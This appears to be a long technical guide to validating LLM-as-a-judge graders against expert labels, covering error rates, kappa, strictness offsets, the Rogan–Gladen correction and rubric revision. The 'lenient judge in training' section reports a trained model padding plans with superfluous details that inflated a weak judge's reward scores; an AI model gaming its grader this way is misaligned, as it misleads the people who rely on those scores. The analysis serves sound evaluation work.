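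Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught under 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%). Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so missing most of them barely affected overall accuracy. The table shows the other measures, calculated from these figures using 96% and 25% for a typical judge.

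| Judge | True-pass rate | True-fail rate | Raw agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 0 | 50% |
| Typical judge | 96% | 25% | 91% | 0.24 | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 82% | 0.22 | 69% |

Raw agreement ranks these judges in exactly the wrong order for catching invalid comments. Kappa separates out the judge that passes everything, but it rates the remaining two about equally, even though Gemini catches more than twice as many invalid comments as the other judge.

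Combining the judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. A rule that rejected a comment whenever at least four judges objected caught 30.9%, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past every judge, so no vote could have caught them.

Jain and colleagues had more success at estimating how good each model was overall. They used the human labels to estimate each judge's two error rates, then worked out what share of a model's comments was really valid. With labels for five models, the estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 percentage points at most, on average over the possible choices of five. An accurate overall estimate does not prevent individual students from receiving wrong comments.

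The study covers one task and models released by 2025, so newer judges may do better. The prompt also described the comments as written by a teaching assistant, which may have made the judges more likely to accept them. Even so, the study's figures are a good reason to check the true-fail rate before relying on any judge.

### The strictness offset

The strictness offset is the judge's average grade minus the experts' on the same items. For pass-or-fail verdicts, that is the difference between their pass rates:

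strictness offset = 78.5% − 70% = +8.5 points

Subtracting the 7 wrong fails from the 24 wrong passes and dividing by 200 gives the same figure. A positive offset means the judge is lenient on average, and a negative one means it is strict. On the five-point scale above, the judge that always scored one point low has an offset of −1, which shows the strictness that weighted kappa did not show.

An offset near zero doesn't mean the judge is accurate, because opposite errors cancel. A judge that wrongly passed 30 transcripts and wrongly failed another 30 would have an offset of exactly zero. The offset also changes with the quality of the product being graded. If θ is the share of items the experts would pass, then:

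offset = (1 − θ) × (1 − true-fail rate) − θ × (1 − true-pass rate)

As the agent improves, the judge has fewer bad transcripts to pass by mistake and more good ones to fail by mistake. This judge's offset is +8.5 points when 70% of transcripts deserve a pass and zero at about 89%. Above that, the judge is too strict on average. A team therefore can't measure the offset once and keep subtracting it from the judge's pass rate.

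### Correcting a judge's pass rate

The two rates do allow a correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Write s for the true-pass rate, f for the true-fail rate and p for the judge's pass rate on a new batch. The judge's passes consist of good items it passes correctly and bad items it passes by mistake:

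p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − f)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θ(s + f − 1) + (1 − f), and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + f − 1) / (s + f − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 85% of a new batch. The corrected pass rate is (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%. A batch of 1,000 would then have about 818 good transcripts and 182 bad ones. The judge passes 777 of the good ones and 73 of the bad ones, for a total of 850. Subtracting the old offset of 8.5 points would give 76.5%, which is too low because the new batch contains fewer bad transcripts.

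The correction applies only to the total. It can't tell the shop which 73 of the 850 passes are wrong.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The judge's error rates are estimates too, and their uncertainty carries over into the result. With n new items, and m_pass and m_fail items that the experts passed and failed, Lee and colleagues give the variance as:

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m_fail + θ² s(1 − s)/m_pass] / (s + f − 1)²

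The terms in the square brackets are the uncertainty in the judge's pass rate on the new batch, its true-fail rate and its true-pass rate. Dividing by J squared magnifies all of them. For confidence intervals, Lee and colleagues also add a small adjustment that helps when there are few labels.

For 1,000 new transcripts and the 200 labels above, the corrected estimate is 82%, with a 95% interval from 74% to 90%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 83% to 87%, which excludes the corrected estimate. Grading an unlimited number of transcripts would narrow the first interval only to between 75% and 89%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the expert labels.

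SkillsMP calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the labelled items at random many times and recalculating the corrected rate each time. Its code keeps the judge's pass rate on the new batch fixed, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty in that rate. This matters little for a very large batch, but would make the interval too narrow for a few hundred transcripts.

A team should also consider having the managers grade a random 200 of the new transcripts. That would give a margin of about 5 points either way, compared with 8 for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than using the same number of expert labels directly. If the judge's two rates are equal, both must be above about 85%, even if it can grade unlimited items. At 90%, its estimate is better only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None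 of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction makes more sense when one set of labels can serve many batches, since the managers would otherwise have to grade 200 more transcripts for each batch.

### Which correction suits which labels

If the labelled items are a random sample of the batch, subtracting the offset is valid after all. The team subtracts the offset it finds in the sample from the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled items. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, this method has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen for any judge that is imperfect but better than chance. A tuned version does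 better still because it relies less on worse judges. If the judge is useless, it uses only the experts' pass rate.

The tuned method can give much narrower intervals than Rogan–Gladen. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict votes on Chatbot Arena, with about 40 to 50 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method and 76 to 96 points with Rogan–Gladen, which is wide enough to give almost no information. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and Rogan–Gladen performs worst with weak judges.

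Rogan–Gladen is more accurate when the proportion of passes in the labelled set differs from that in the batch, as it will if the team deliberately labelled equal numbers of passes and fails. It assumes that the judge's error rates on good and bad items are the same in both sets, but the proportions of good and bad items can differ. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirms this in a test against its own method. About 51% of the test items were positive. When the labelled set contained 30% or 70% positives, the paper's method was off by 14 points, while Rogan–Gladen was off by less than one on average.

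### When the correction breaks

Rogan–Gladen is useless when J is near zero, because the judge then passes good and bad items at almost the same rate. Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the observed pass rate. An error of one percentage point becomes 1.8 points at a J of 0.55 and ten points at 0.1. If the example judge passed 97% of a batch, the formula would give an impossible 104%, which SkillsMP's procedure caps at 100%.

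A change in the judge's error rates is harder to notice. Suppose a new version of the support agent writes "you're verified" more convincingly, and the judge's true-fail rate drops from 60% to 40%. An observed pass rate of 85% would then mean only 71% of the transcripts were good. The shop would still calculate 82%, and it couldn't detect the error from its old labels.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but with Mistral Large as judge, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval from −49 to −19. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so no shared set could fit both. With separate error rates, the interval ran from −64 to +53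 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. Even a difference in J too small to detect can distort the comparison. On maths questions, the two models were within 0.3 points of each other, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Applying the same correction to both models still made Gemma appear 5.7 or 8.9 points worse, depending on the judge, and the intervals for those gaps excluded zero.

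The same problem arises when one model gets different prompts. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that the error in a comparison is the difference between the judge's offsets in the two conditions. Crayton asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists, and used an automatic scorer to flag answers that made unsupported claims. The scorer's overall F1 was 0.916, but the share of sound answers it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts. With only 48 answers per prompt, that spread could be due to chance.

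A larger check, on 300 matched cases, gave firmer evidence. The scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a prompt that expressed certainty than after a neutral one. Another language model, whose labels served as the reference, found only 2.3 points more, which might be no difference. The gap is therefore between two automatic graders, with no human reference. Crayton also tried Rogan–Gladen on a different pair of prompts, using the 48 labelled answers for each, and got an interval from −15 to +20 points.

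### Where common thresholds come from

Chrome for Developers wants a kappa of 0.61 from experts, which it calls the standard for substantial agreement. The label comes from the statisticians Landis and Koch, who divided the kappa scale into bands in 1977 and acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Researchers now use similar labels for LLM judges. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which covers replies to people with psychosis, describes judges' kappas of 0.75 and 0.68 as substantial and 0.56 as moderate. Kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. *AdversaBench* (2026), by contrast, calls kappas from 0.6 to 0.8 moderate.

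SkillsMP advises against using kappa to compare a judge with expert labels. It sets a target of 90% and a minimum of 80% for both the true-pass rate and the true-fail rate, but gives no data to support either number.

The two rules can conflict. The judge in the 200-item example has a kappa of about 0.60, on the border of "substantial", but its true-fail rate of 60% is far below SkillsMP's minimum. A judge with both rates at 90% meets SkillsMP's target almost exactly, yet if 5% of transcripts are bad, its kappa is only 0.43 and about two-thirds of its fail verdicts are wrong. Whether that many wrong verdicts is acceptable depends on how long a manager needs to check each one.

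SkillsMP's rule is the better starting point of the two because it limits both kinds of error and doesn't depend on the mix of items. Lee and colleagues' results also give some support for aiming above 85%, at least when estimating a pass rate. Arize sells monitoring software for AI systems, and its guide *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment* rejects universal thresholds because the right level depends on how ambiguous the task is and on the consequences of a wrong decision. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) also avoids a fixed cut-off for kappa, and compares its judge with the range of values among five human annotators.

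The shop can set its own target by working out how many errors each rate would produce. If it handles 10,000 refunds a month and agents skip the check in 5% of them, a judge with a true-fail rate of 60% misses 200 of the 500 skipped checks, and one with a rate of 90% misses 50. A judge with a true-pass rate of 95% sends a manager 475 transcripts in which the agent did the check, and one with a rate of 90% sends 950. The shop should then compare its target with the lower end of the confidence interval for the judge's measured rate.

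## How vague rubrics make judges too strict, too lenient or too sure

The strictness offset shows that a judge and the experts apply different standards, but not why. The cause is often a criterion too vague to settle every item. It may leave open how much of a requirement is enough, what to do when something it refers to is missing, which differently worded answers count as the same, or how serious a fault has to be. Experts who work on the same product tend to fill these gaps in the same way, often without noticing them. A judge has only the prompt and its training to go on, so the rule it uses to fill them can differ from the experts' and can change with the item, the model or the prompt.

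### One criterion under three readings

Suppose a company's research agent writes reports, and one criterion in the rubric is "the report is well sourced". Anthropic points out that a market scan, due diligence for an acquisition and a scientific report all need different standards here. A judge could reasonably read the criterion in at least three ways:

- Coverage: most factual claims have a citation.
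- Support: every factual claim has a citation, and the cited page backs it up.
- Authority: the main conclusions rest on authoritative sources, such as official statistics.

The table applies each reading to four invented reports with 20 factual claims each.

| Report | Coverage | Support | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 claims cited and backed up, but only by company blogs | Pass | Pass | Fail |
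| 18 claims cited to official statistics, two minor ones uncited | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| All 20 claims cited to official statistics, but three of the pages don't back up the minor claims they are cited for | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The eight main claims cited to official statistics, 12 minor ones uncited | Fail | Fail | Pass |

If the experts grade for coverage and the judge grades for support, the experts pass three of the four reports and the judge passes one, so the judge's strictness offset is −50 points. If they swap interpretations, the offset is +50. Neither offset comes from misreading a report. If the experts grade for authority and the judge grades for coverage, both pass three reports and the offset is zero, even though they disagree about the first and last reports.

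Each reading leaves some cases unresolved. "Most" could mean 11 claims or 18. A study named in the text without a link may or may not count as a citation. Some subjects have no official statistics to cite. An invented source is far worse than a dead link, but the criterion gives a judge no reason to treat them differently.

### When judges fail what experts pass

The largest gap in strictness between judges and experts comes from a study of research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write a plan for a given research goal. They recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans with the untrained model's on 100 goals, with three experts per goal. Each goal had a rubric of about ten criteria, such as whether a proposed system would run without manual intervention. The experts marked each criterion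 as satisfied or not, and three judges graded the same criteria.

The judges agreed with the majority of experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts found a criterion violated, but only 22% to 49% of the time when they found it satisfied. The table shows the results for the trained model's plans. The last two columns are derived from the paper's agreement figures, which imply that the experts passed about 84% of the criteria.

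| Judge | True-fail rate | True-pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Strictness offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 95.0% | 29.3% | 25% | −59 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96.2% | 34.1% | 29% | −55 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.2% | 45.5% | 40% | −44 points |

The high true-fail rates are less impressive than they look, because a judge that fails three-quarters of everything will match most of the experts' fails. Jain and colleagues found the opposite pattern with comments on student programs, where judges passed nearly everything. So language models aren't inherently strict or lenient, and a team can't assume which way its own judge will err.

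Goel and colleagues think the likely cause is partial fulfilment. The experts generally passed a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The judges had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines for each criterion, including whether it was specific, well justified and no more expensive than necessary, and a single violation meant a fail. A plan could meet the stated requirement and still fail the criterion because a cheaper method would have worked.

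The study is imperfect evidence about vagueness because the prompt gave the judges their strict rule. If the experts were free to decide for themselves how much was enough, much of the gap comes from the two sides applying different standards to the same criterion. The experts also had 45 minutes for each comparison and may have missed some real flaws, so the gap alone doesn't show which side was right.

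The guidelines left room for interpretation, and the judges interpreted them differently. Kappa between pairs of judges was 0.57 to 0.63 on whether a plan handled everything in the criterion, but only about 0.20 to 0.35 on whether it contained overlooked flaws or had a well-justified rationale. Gemini was the most lenient of the three, with scores often 1.5 to 2 times as high as Claude's from the same instructions.

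### A lenient judge in training

Goel and colleagues trained their model with reinforcement learning, using a judge's grades as the reward. They found that the smaller models they could run themselves as judges were often too lenient instead of too strict. Telling the judge to list a plan's weaknesses before grading it made it stricter and brought it closer to Claude 4 Sonnet. But Claude was itself far stricter than the experts, so a team that corrects one judge by comparing it with another may be moving it away from the people it is meant to match.

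The leniency affected what the model learned. After about 120 training steps, the training judge's scores kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose with them. The plans had gained superfluous details, which the researchers suspect inflated the weaker training judge's scores. On cost and effort, the training judge's scores rose while Claude's fell.

The experts' opinions were consistent with Claude's. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons overall, but in only 36.4% on feasibility, which includes avoiding needless complexity. The guideline leaves the judge to decide how much complexity a plan needs, and this judge was too lenient. A stronger judge might have applied the same wording correctly, so it is hard to tell how much of the leniency came from the weak model and how much from the vague guideline.

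### When judges grade below human raters

Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges graded low more consistently. They compared Jev, the model that returns only probabilities, and three language models with human raters on seven datasets with ordered levels. The datasets covered essays, chatbot conversations and answers to general questions. The judges received written criteria and level descriptions, but no graded examples. On six of the seven datasets, all four judges graded lower on average than the human raters.

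On five of the six datasets, the judges' grades averaged between 0.09 and 0.56 of a level below the human labels. The gap was largest on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, where it ranged from 0.77 to 1.28 levels on a five-level scale. Human raters' labels were in the top two levels 36% of the time, but no judge put more than about 4% of its grades there. Part of the gap arose because the researchers averaged two raters' scores and rounded half-levels up, which added 0.23 levels to the labels.

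The judges still ranked the essays in roughly the right order, but they graded them too low. When Rao and Callison-Burch added one level to every grade, exact agreement with the human labels rose from 13–30% to 47–60%. The human raters agreed exactly with each other 51% of the time.

One possible reason is that the raters, who had trained on learners' essays, knew how many errors to expect and the judges didn't. For grammar, level 1 means errors "throughout", level 2 "many" errors and level 3 "some", and the judges' criterion defined the top level as "native-like facility". In one essay, Gemini found errors in virtually every clause and chose level 1, as did the other judges. Both raters chose level 2, possibly because they were comparing the essay with other learners' writing rather than a native speaker's.

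The judges did better where the level descriptions named things they could look for. The descriptions for cohesion mention transitional phrases and other linking devices, and the judges matched the labels 36% to 45% of the time, close to the 45% agreement between raters. On grammar, the judges matched the labels only 0.4% to 19% of the time, while raters agreed with each other 50% of the time. This suggests that concrete wording helps, but the essays were graded on only six traits, which also differed in other ways.

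### When the labels depend on unwritten rules

The same words can also mean different things to raters in different settings. Rao and Callison-Burch applied the same criterion, whether a reply was interesting or dull, to two collections of chat replies. Raters gave the top level in 59% of their ratings on PersonaChat, where people chat in character, and 35% on Topical-Chat, where replies draw on supplied facts. The judges graded 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low on PersonaChat but at most 0.31 too low on Topical-Chat. Adding a level to every grade greatly improved their accuracy on PersonaChat but reduced it on Topical-Chat.

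Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the raters judged interest relative to the other replies in the collection. The collections also differ in other ways, so this is only one possible explanation. Whatever the cause, a team that reuses a criterion across products may find that a correction that works on one set of conversations makes the judge worse on another.

Another criterion was whether a reply made good use of the fact supplied with the conversation. In 18 cases, no fact was supplied. The raters passed all 18, presumably because there was nothing to use, while each language model failed 12 or 13 of them. Both verdicts are defensible, and the criterion included no instruction for a missing fact.

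The judges were too lenient on a third criterion, whether a reply was understandable. Its instructions were to ignore whether the reply was otherwise well formed, but the raters failed some replies that contradicted themselves. No judge failed more than about a third of the 23 replies the raters failed.

In some cases the LLM judges followed the criterion more closely than the human raters did. Two of three raters gave the top level, "entirely accurate", to an answer claiming that an SD card needs no power supply. All the judges chose "partially accurate", though some may not have noticed the mistake. The raters may have thought one technical slip unimportant in an otherwise useful answer. If the team wants to allow such slips, the rubric has to include that standard. If not, the labels are wrong.

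### Other explanations for the low grades

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest unstated rating conventions as one possible cause of the shortfall, an explanation they reached only after looking at the errors. The judges might also share habits from training, read criteria too literally or be reluctant to give top grades. A general bias towards failing replies is less likely, because the judges passed too many of those that raters found hard to understand.

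Noisy labels alone can't explain the essay results. Random mistakes by raters would make the judge's scores look too high about as often as too low, but 99.5% of Jev's errors on the essays were too low. The language models' shared prompt can't be the common cause either, because Jev also graded low and never received it.

The strongest evidence that the wording alone isn't to blame comes from Perplexity's Decider, another model that returns only probabilities. Given the same essay criteria without examples, it matched the human labels exactly 51.0% of the time in its better setup, almost as often as the raters matched each other. Nothing Perplexity has disclosed about the model's training explains this. A judge can therefore apply a vague criterion without grading low, but the result depends on the model's defaults, which may or may not suit the team.

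A direct test would change only the rubric's text. Rao and Callison-Burch did not run this test, but they suggest giving the judges sample essays for each level, replacing the grammar descriptions with observable features, and removing the reference to native speakers.

### How the model and prompt change the standard

Whether a judge was too strict or too lenient on pass-or-fail criteria depended on both the model and the task. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 2.2 percentage points more of the students' chemistry answers than the human labels did, but 13.8 points fewer of the health chatbot's replies. Gemini 3.8 Flash was 6.8 points too strict on chemistry, but its pass rate on health almost exactly matched the physicians'. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 3.9 points too lenient on chemistry and 1.5 points too strict on health. A team that switches judge models therefore changes how strictly it grades, even if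 it keeps the same rubric.

Rao and Callison-Burch varied the instructions surrounding the criterion they gave Jev. One version contained only the criterion. The other also explicitly asked whether the answer satisfied the criterion, and defined a pass as the described content being present. On the chemistry answers, these two short additions lowered Jev's pass rate from 78.4% to 67.9%, closing over half of the gap to the 59.5% pass rate in the human labels. Jev's true-fail rate rose from 39% to 65%, while its true-pass rate stayed at 90%.

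The largest gain, 43 points of accuracy, came on "any additional energy becomes kinetic energy", a statement of chemistry with no mention of what the judge should check. On the health replies, the same instructions improved judging on five of 34 criteria and worsened it on nine. The worst affected criterion required a reply to contain no harmful inaccuracies. A definition based on something being present fits badly with a requirement that something be absent. Each criterion had few replies, so the individual changes are uncertain, but general instructions clearly don't suit every criterion.

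### How much of the CORE-Bench rise came from grading

Grading accounts for only about a third of the rise in Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score from 42% to 95%, though the rise is often cited as an example of how badly grading can go wrong. According to Kapoor (2025), *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the score rose from 42% to 78% when the model ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, instead of the benchmark's standard software. Correcting the grading and removing an impossible task then raised it to 95%.

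The split might have been different if the researchers had regraded the answers before changing the software. They regraded answers from the stronger setup, and a weaker one may have produced fewer correct answers for the code to reject. The software change also didn't help every model. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the standard software and 42% with Claude Code.

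The grading errors came from code rather than a language model judge, but the underlying problem was the same, because the rules for which answers count as equivalent were incomplete. The code accepted any answer within a statistical range around the results of three manual runs of each task. If all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and an answer that differed only by rounding failed. Some tasks were also ambiguous, and the code accepted only one of the valid interpretations. Eight tasks needed regrading for these reasons.

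Kapoor reports that many of these errors became visible only when agents got better. When the benchmark was new, the best agents scored around 20%, so few reached a correct answer in an unexpected way. Later agents often did, so a team should recheck its rubric after its product improves substantially.

Anthropic describes a similar fault in tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Some tasks asked the agent to reach a stated score, but the grading required it to exceed that score, which the agent had no way of knowing. Models that followed the instruction failed, while models that ignored the target did better.

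### When a judge is too sure

A vague criterion can make a judge too sure, because its confidence may leave out the chance that experts interpret the criterion differently. Suppose the judge takes "well sourced" to mean that every claim needs a citation, and it finds two claims without one. The report clearly fails under that interpretation, so the judge may report 99% confidence. But if the experts only care whether the main conclusions are sourced, and they are, the verdict is wrong.

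Jev's grades for how interesting raters would find chat replies look like an example of this. On PersonaChat, it chose the wrong level for 83% of the 59 replies, although it gave its chosen answer a probability of roughly 79% on average. On the dataset's other criteria, such as naturalness, it was wrong less than 3% of the time when its confidence was in the top band.

On the learners' essays, Jev was wrong about 86% to 87% of the time whether its confidence was moderate or high. Rao and Callison-Burch found five criteria across their datasets on which Jev tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right, and it graded too low on all five. Low grading did not always come with misleading confidence. Jev also graded the essays' vocabulary more than a level too low, but its confidence there still gave some indication of which grades were right. A team that sends only low-confidence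 verdicts to a person will miss many errors on criteria where Jev is at least as confident when it is wrong.

### Why agreement between judges can be misleading

Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models repeat Jev's most confident errors. They used 12 errors from each of the seven datasets with ordered levels, and 242 of the three models' 252 verdicts on these 84 items (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

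The 50.3% expected from independent errors already accounts for a shared tendency to grade low, because the researchers calculated it from how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. Larger models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of the errors, so a stronger second judge would have helped little.

Disagreement among the raters may explain part of this. On the datasets with several ratings per item, the raters had split on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. In those cases the label was an average that some raters disagreed with, so "error" may be too strong a word. But on the health replies, the language models repeated Jev's confident errors in 32 of 36 verdicts, where ten would be expected. The physicians had been unanimous on 11 of those 12 items. Most of the items had only two physicians, and the dataset excluded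 ties, but a judge that repeated the error on a unanimous item still contradicted every physician who had graded it.

The result was similar for the Decider's most confident errors. The language models repeated 86.5% of them, compared with an expected 47.9%. The essays were again an exception, as the models repeated the Decider's errors there no more often than expected.

### Whether vague wording causes the overconfidence

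Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that Jev's confidence reflects how clearly the criterion's text points to one answer. Other judges given the same text would then reach the same answer, and all of them would be wrong whenever the raters used an unwritten rule. This would explain why so many judges share the same confident errors. But shared training could also explain it, and their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

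The study also didn't measure the language models' confidence, so their repeated errors show that they agreed with Jev but not how sure they were. Goel and colleagues didn't test how wording affects confidence either.

Rao and Callison-Burch came closest to testing how a vague rubric affects a judge's confidence when they measured how added instructions changed the probabilities of the two models that return them. On the full set of chemistry answers, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency fell from 8.9 to 6.2 percentage points for Jev and from 10.7 to 5.6 for the Decider. On the health replies, Jev's gap barely changed, from 7.4 to 7.0, and the Decider's grew from 9.7 to 14.8. More explicit instructions can therefore make a judge's confidence either more accurate or less accurate. The criteria stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a vague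 criterion.

To test whether vague wording causes overconfidence, a team could have one judge grade the same reports twice, giving a probability each time, first for "the report is well sourced" and then for a version that states the experts' rule. If it does, the judge's confidence should be about the same in both rounds, but its verdicts should be wrong more often in the first.

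## Revising the rubric and prompt against expert labels

Before changing the prompt, the team has to find out why the judge and the expert disagreed, because different causes need different fixes. Rewriting a criterion won't correct an expert's misreading of the transcript, and switching to a stronger model won't help if the judge never received the tool log.

### The revision loop

The team starts with a first version of the prompt, the experts' labels and written reasons for the development set, and a held-out set that nobody opens until the end. The loop then has six steps:

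1. Run the judge on the whole development set. Save its verdicts and explanations with the exact prompt and model version.
2. Calculate the true-pass rate, the true-fail rate and the strictness offset.
3. Read every disagreement next to the expert's reason, and assign it a cause: wrong label, missing evidence, vague criterion or judge error.
4. Correct the labels and supply the missing evidence. Then change one thing in the prompt, starting with whatever causes the most disagreements.
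5. Run the judge on the whole development set again, including the items it already got right, and count how many verdicts the change fixed and how many it broke.
6. Repeat until the judge reaches the target or the remaining disagreements have nothing in common. Then run it once on the held-out set.

A label is wrong if the expert looks again and agrees that she overlooked something. Evidence is missing if she relied on something that wasn't in the judge's prompt. The team can tell a vague criterion from a judge error by showing the transcript and the criterion to someone who knows the work but didn't help write the rubric. If that person could defend the judge's verdict, the criterion is vague. If the judge's explanation contradicts the transcript, the judge made an error.

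Correcting expert labels only where the judge disagreed will raise agreement even if the judge is no better, because nobody looks for mistakes that the judge and the expert share. An expert should therefore also recheck some of the items on which the judge and the expert agreed, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

A judge can also reason correctly and return the wrong verdict. Han and Kim (2026) saw this in preliminary checks for *Agreement Without Alignment*. One criterion from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, passes a reply only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. Han and Kim wrote a test reply that consisted entirely of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that the reply should fail, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same verdict but returned only a score, so they couldn't tell why. Rewording the criterion so that "met" describes good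 behaviour might prevent this error, and an explanation at least makes it visible.

If the judge writes explanations during development, it should also write them in use, because asking for them may change its verdicts. HealthBench's official grading prompt has the judge write an explanation before its verdict. Han and Kim's five judges agreed less with the physicians when given that prompt (macro F1 of 0.619) than when given a prompt for a score alone (0.681). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The prompts also differed in other ways, so the explanation may not have caused the difference.

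A judge may change some verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. On HealthBench, GPT-6 Luna's verdicts differed in 8.6% of comparisons between identical runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5, with its randomness setting at zero, always repeated its verdict. Running the original prompt twice before revising it shows how many verdicts will change without any revision.

### One criterion through two revisions

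Suppose the refund shop has 250 labelled transcripts. It reserves 50 as possible examples for the prompt and puts 100 in the development set and 100 in the held-out set. It starts with the criterion used so far:

> Version 1: The agent verified the customer's identity.

The judge disagrees with the managers on 24 development transcripts. In three, a manager overlooked the identity check in a long log, and she corrects her label. In another three, the shop's software had cut off the end of the log before sending it to the judge, so the team repairs the software. That leaves 18 disagreements. After the corrections, half of the managers' labels are passes and half are fails.

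The judge misread the log in three of the 18. The other 15 come from questions that the criterion leaves open. One detail might be enough, the check might be allowed to come after the refund, and the agent might be required to use the identity tool. The managers' reasons show that they agree on all three questions, so the team writes down their answers:

> Version 2: The agent matched at least two details the customer gave against the account record before issuing a refund. It may do this with the identity tool or by reading the record.

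This removes all 15 disagreements but creates seven new ones. In those seven transcripts, the customer's details were wrong and the agent refused the refund. The managers had passed the agent for doing its job, and so had the judge under version 1. But version 2 requires a match, so the judge now fails the agent. The team rewrites the criterion again:

> Version 3: Before issuing a refund, the agent compared at least two details supplied by the customer with the account record, and they matched. The agent may use the identity tool or read the record itself. If the agent issued no refund, return a pass.

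| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes a check made after the refund | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge passes a check of only one detail | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge fails an agent that read the record itself | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge fails an agent that refused a refund after a mismatch | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Judge passes an agent that revealed a customer's address but issued no refund | 0 | 0 | 1 |
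| Judge misreads the log (two wrong passes, one wrong fail) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All disagreements | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| True-pass rate | 90% | 84% | 98% |
| True-fail rate | 74% | 96% | 94% |
| Strictness offset | +8 points | −6 points | +2 points |

Version 2 raised raw agreement from 82% to 90%, but it also changed the judge from lenient to strict. A team that looked only at agreement might have stopped revising at that point and started failing agents for turning away impostors.

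Version 3 creates one new disagreement. An agent gave a customer's address to someone it hadn't verified, and the managers failed it for that even though it issued no refund. A separate criterion about disclosing personal data would be clearer than another exception.

### Decision rules and labelled examples

Versions 2 and 3 add decision rules for borderline cases. These rules take little work to write because the experts' written reasons often already contain them. Evidence that they help is mixed. When Rao and Callison-Burch added instructions to a judge's prompt, its grading of chemistry answers improved, but its grading on health criteria got worse for more criteria than it improved.

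Han and Kim summarise two other studies of rubric changes. Huynh and colleagues (2026) found that judges tend to agree more with human graders when given added context and representative examples, and less when rubrics are more complex. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that agreement rose with concrete examples but fell when a language model expanded the criteria. A short rule in an expert's words is therefore a safer first attempt than a long list of exceptions written by a model.

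Giving a judge labelled examples can help as much as training it, though this depends on the model. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had open models grade answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and measured how well the grades correlated with human ratings. They gave each model up to three rated examples per language and criterion. They also trained separate versions of each model on 5,683 human ratings, some with further training on human preferences.

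| Judge | Original model | With examples | Best version trained on ratings | Best version also trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 0.106 | 0.184 | 0.127 | 0.136 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.124 | 0.166 | 0.164 | 0.155 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.098 | 0.107 |

Examples worked best for Sarvam-M, made little difference to Aya Expanse, and did about as well as training for Gemma 3. All these correlations are low, so even the best version was a poor substitute for the human raters. The raters weren't described as experts, and the results might differ for criteria with clearer answers.

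### Reference answers

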